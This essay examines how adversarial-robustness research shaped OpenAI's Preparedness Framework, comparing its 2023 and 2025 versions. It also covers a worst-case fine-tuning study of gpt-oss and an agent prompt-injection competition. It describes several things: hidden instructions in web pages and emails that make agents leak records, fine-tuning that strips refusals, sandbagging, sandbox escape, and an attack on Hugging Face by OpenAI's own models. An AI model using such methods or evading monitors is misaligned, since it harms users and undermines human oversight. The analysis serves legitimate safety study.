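OpenAI sets out its rules in the Preparedness Framework. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on December 18, 2023, without naming the authors. Mądry led the preparedness team at the time. In his talk nine days earlier, he said that OpenAI was finishing the framework and that the whole company had helped shape the part on how it makes decisions. In a statement to a Senate forum, he described the framework in some of the same phrases that OpenAI then published. His team therefore probably wrote much of it, but it isn't clear which parts were his own.

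One of the example tests resembles Mądry's earlier work. It measures whether long conversations with a digital "friend" change people's political opinions, and he had warned the Senate about such a "friend" in June 2023. But that worry came from his interest in democracy, not from robustness research.

OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, again without naming authors. Quiñonero Candela had helped to prepare the revision before he left the team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) differs from the 2023 version in several ways:

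| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Size of harm | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
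| Rule for release | Risk must be Medium or lower after safeguards | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Other risks | A continuous search for "unknown unknowns" | Five research categories |

### Threat models and thresholds

In the 2025 version, OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model crosses the High threshold if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. This specifies the attacker, as a threat model in robustness research does. Without those details, nobody could test whether a model helps people make weapons, because an expert may need no help and a beginner may fail even with a lot of it.

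OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework described the people a model might help, such as anyone who had taken an introductory biology course. The 2025 version was the first to require a threat model for every tracked category, with approval from the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Capability thresholds have no counterpart in classic robustness research. When Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, no one had committed to act if the figure fell below a set level. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

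The blogger thezvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the 2023 version's Critical thresholds seemed too high, given how much could go wrong at that level. OpenAI first seriously faced a possible Critical rating in August 2026, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level for cybersecurity. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Some Astra training met its new security requirements, but much of the other work remained paused. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

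In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Years of breaking image classifiers would have given Mądry or Kolter little guidance on how long a company should stop training.

### Adaptive attacks and capability elicitation

Adaptive attacks and capability elicitation follow the same logic, because testers can try only some of the methods open to a real attacker. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be everything an attacker could do to get dangerous work out of a model, and $\mathcal{T}$ the part of it that the testers tried. If $s(a)$ is the model's score on a dangerous task when someone uses method $a$, then

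$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{T}} s(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a)$$

The danger depends on the highest score an attacker could reach, which may be higher than any score the testers measure. Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards at a score of 50, and its testers' best methods score 38, 41 and 44. The company would not add the safeguards, even if an attacker could reach 55 with a method the testers had missed.

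OpenAI accepts this point in the 2025 version, which treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". (Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' 46% was an upper limit because a better attack could only lower it.) To narrow the gap between the result and what the model can do, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available.

The 2023 version was weaker on this point. OpenAI planned to judge its safeguards by repeating the capability tests with them in place, an approach it called "flawed" in 2025. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge even though it still has the knowledge, and anyone who gets past the refusals can use it. Robustness researchers had seen the same mistake many times, in defences that worked only against standard attacks. OpenAI also said in 2023 that it would look for the worst known case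 even with safeguards in place, so its testers might have caught some of these failures. But the mistake is surprising in a document from Mądry's team, and OpenAI corrected it only after he had left.

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI expects separate evidence for each safeguard, such as how much effort expert attackers need to defeat it. OpenAI also lists adversarial training as a possible safeguard, which is the clearest trace of robustness research in either version.

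A capable model might also do badly on purpose during elicitation, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". Adaptive attacks on image classifiers never had this difficulty, because those classifiers can't tell that someone is testing them. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it plans either to find a way around it or to assume a cautiously high score.

### A worst-case estimate for a downloadable model

The new work that most closely matches the old robustness methods is a study OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download and retrain. When OpenAI launched Mądry's team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it asked how malicious actors might use its models if they stole them, but they could get gpt-oss without stealing it.

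In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This assumption limits what the attacker can do, as the set of allowed changes does in Mądry and colleagues' objective, except that the attacker trains the model further instead of altering pixels.

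Extra training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero. Wallace and colleagues then trained it further on biology and, separately, on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was already free to download. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

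The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 still did better. Neither model managed to break into simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system would probably give up.

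OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study contributed to the decision to release the model.

The estimate could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that someone could put back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't retrain the rival models, which could make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their results also go out of date quickly. The best hacking model they tested in August 2025 was well below High, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical 13 months later.

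Only the maximisation half of the min-max objective carried over. Wallace and colleagues searched for the worst case, but OpenAI did not then train gpt-oss to reduce it. OpenAI had removed about half of some of the biology data before training, which might have acted as a defence. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without that reduction, so there was no sign that it had helped.

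None of the eight well-known movers co-wrote the study. But Wallace had published attacks on language models since 2019, and in 2024 he and Steinhardt co-wrote a paper on covertly retraining models for harm. The study also cites a 2024 paper, co-written by Carlini, on how well safeguards last in downloadable models. Robustness research therefore influenced this work through its literature and less famous researchers.

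### Unfamiliar inputs and unknown risks

Out-of-distribution detection and the search for unknown risks have little in common beyond the idea that tests can miss things. Hendrycks and Gimpel could score every input because they had a classifier trained on familiar examples, but no similar set of past catastrophes exists for identifying a new one. In 2023 OpenAI planned to find unknown risks by following research, watching how people misused its models, and reviewing its list of risk categories, much as a safety team in any industry might.

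The example scorecard in the 2023 version lists "unknown unknowns" as "Low" risk both before and after safeguards. The entries are only illustrations, but they show how awkward the comparison is, because nobody can sensibly call a risk low before knowing what it is.

The 2025 version has no separate process for unknown unknowns. Its five research categories, which include sandbagging and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, cover dangers that OpenAI has already identified but can't yet measure well or doesn't consider a direct cause of severe harm. A risk must be measurable to become a tracked category. This requirement makes the framework easier to apply, but it could leave a serious danger outside the main rules because nobody has designed a good test for it.

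The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models in the summer of 2026 was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI had foreseen the danger but had not guarded against it everywhere. In 2025 it had written that a model able to get past sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted programs, could undermine its control of every other risk. After the attack, it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

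### 1.8 million attacks on AI agents

Kolter's work at Gray Swan AI follows directly from robustness research. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the company ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions for a user. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and prizes totaled $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Kolter co-wrote, describes the design and results.

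The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office or an online shop. Participants won by making an agent break its rules, for example by getting it to reveal another patient's records. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results immediately and could try again. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session, which could include several attempts, was 12.7%.

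Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when the attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, compared with 5.7% when the attacker wrote to the agent directly. Every model broke its rules at least once in every setting.

Gray Swan then tested 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition, with 4,700 of the successful attacks. One try was enough to make a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with ten tries the figure was close to 100% for most models. The attacks were hand-picked, so an ordinary attacker would do worse. But attackers share methods that work, and a bank or hospital needs to know how its agent would fare against them.

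Kolter concludes that models won't become robust just by getting larger. In the competition, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on general tests, but it wasn't correspondingly better at resisting attacks. Two small OpenAI models of similar ability, o3-mini and o4-mini, differed a good deal in how well they resisted. More capable models did tend to be somewhat harder to attack, but Anthropic's Claude models resisted best, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter too.

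Kolter has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Gray Swan sells protection against such attacks. However, the British and American government institutes helped judge the entries, and competing developers helped fund the contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that covered 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. This time, attackers found no successful attack for some combinations of model and behaviour. That may be a sign of progress, but the tasks were different and some combinations may have had fewer attempts.

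### Harms that robustness research leaves out

Kolter divides AI risk into four kinds: harm from models that make mistakes, harmful use of models that work, social effects, and loss of control. Classic robustness research is mainly about mistakes, including those that an attacker causes, such as by altering a stop sign so that a car's classifier misreads it. A model that helps someone make a dangerous virus is an example of the second kind of risk, because the harm depends on the model giving correct information.

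Robustness researchers want the highest accuracy they can get under attack, whereas Wallace and colleagues were relieved when the retrained model did badly at hacking. Robustness methods can still help prevent harmful use, because a jailbreak causes a mistake about which requests to refuse. But they can't show how much a working model would help a terrorist. Estimating that requires knowledge of biology and of what terrorists already find easy.

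Robustness research contributes even less to work on social effects. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria, and said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Harmful manipulation later reappeared in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI meets laws in California and the European Union.

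Some robustness methods help with loss of control. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI suggests training an agent to behave as badly as possible and checking whether monitors catch it, which is an adaptive attack with the AI system as the attacker. OpenAI also wants evidence that a model keeps to human values in new situations, which is a distribution shift problem. But ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and noted that OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked. Wong and Kolter proved a robustness guarantee for a digit classifier, but nobody can give a similar guarantee for an agent that might deceive its monitors.

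### Anthropic's earlier policy

The best evidence against a large role for robustness research is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which came out three months before OpenAI's framework and had a similar structure. Anthropic modelled its capability levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both companies compared the help a model gives with what people could get from textbooks and search engines. Anthropic promised to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, and OpenAI whenever it had doubled.

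In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI credited other organisations' responsible scaling policies and linked to a post by ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI* (2023), published the day the framework came out, described it as OpenAI's version of such a policy. "Responsible scaling policy" was the first term to catch on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI did not credit any robustness paper in either version.

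It isn't clear who drafted Anthropic's policy, which makes the comparison less decisive. ARC Evals, which helped to popularise the idea, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and neither Christiano nor Anthropic's leaders were mainly known for robustness. But they knew the subject. Amodei had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, and in 2018 Christiano and Tom Brown, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had written a paper on adversarial examples with Carlini, Olsson and others. Anthropic's policy therefore shows that people without a career in robustness could devise this kind of framework, but robustness research may still have influenced them.

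### Computer security as a common source

Both robustness researchers and the people who wrote these policies borrowed from computer security. Before anyone had fooled a deep network with altered pixels, security specialists were already writing threat models, assuming that attackers knew how a system worked, and paying outsiders to find flaws. Several robustness researchers learned these practices from security specialists. For example, Carlini's doctoral supervisor, David Wagner, was a computer-security professor.

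OpenAI also drew directly on computer security. In the 2025 version, it promised to follow established security standards, give staff only the access they need, and protect its models with several independent barriers. After the attack on Hugging Face, it isolated risky programs from the internet and added monitoring that it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. Any company guarding against hackers might take similar steps.

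Robustness research made its own contribution because AI models fail differently from ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but developers can't do that when a cleverly worded request causes a model to fail. They have to retrain the model or put filters around it, then search for new requests that still cause failures. Robustness researchers had been repeating that process for years.

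### How much did the background matter?

A robustness background seems to have mattered most to people who attack models or design such attacks. Kolter's competition and much of Carlini's work on jailbreaks at Anthropic are robustness research on a new kind of system. Someone without their experience could have organised either project, but would probably have been slower to spot a weak test.

Robustness methods seem to have mattered less to the people who ran preparedness. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, which came out nine months after Mądry left the team, is closer to robustness research than the 2023 version. It requires threat models, warns that tests give only a lower bound, and has a better way of judging safeguards. If Mądry's background had strongly shaped the rules, the 2023 version should be the closer one. Quiñonero Candela helped prepare the 2025 version, but his own field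 was distribution shift, and these changes mostly concern attackers.

Mądry could still have had an influence despite the timing, because he may have started work that others finished, and OpenAI had to write the 2023 version quickly in a field with little science to draw on. But by 2025, OpenAI had less famous staff with experience of attacks on AI models, including Wallace and Jain. Robustness ideas are at least as likely to have reached OpenAI's work through them and the papers they had read as through the two well-known men who had led the team.
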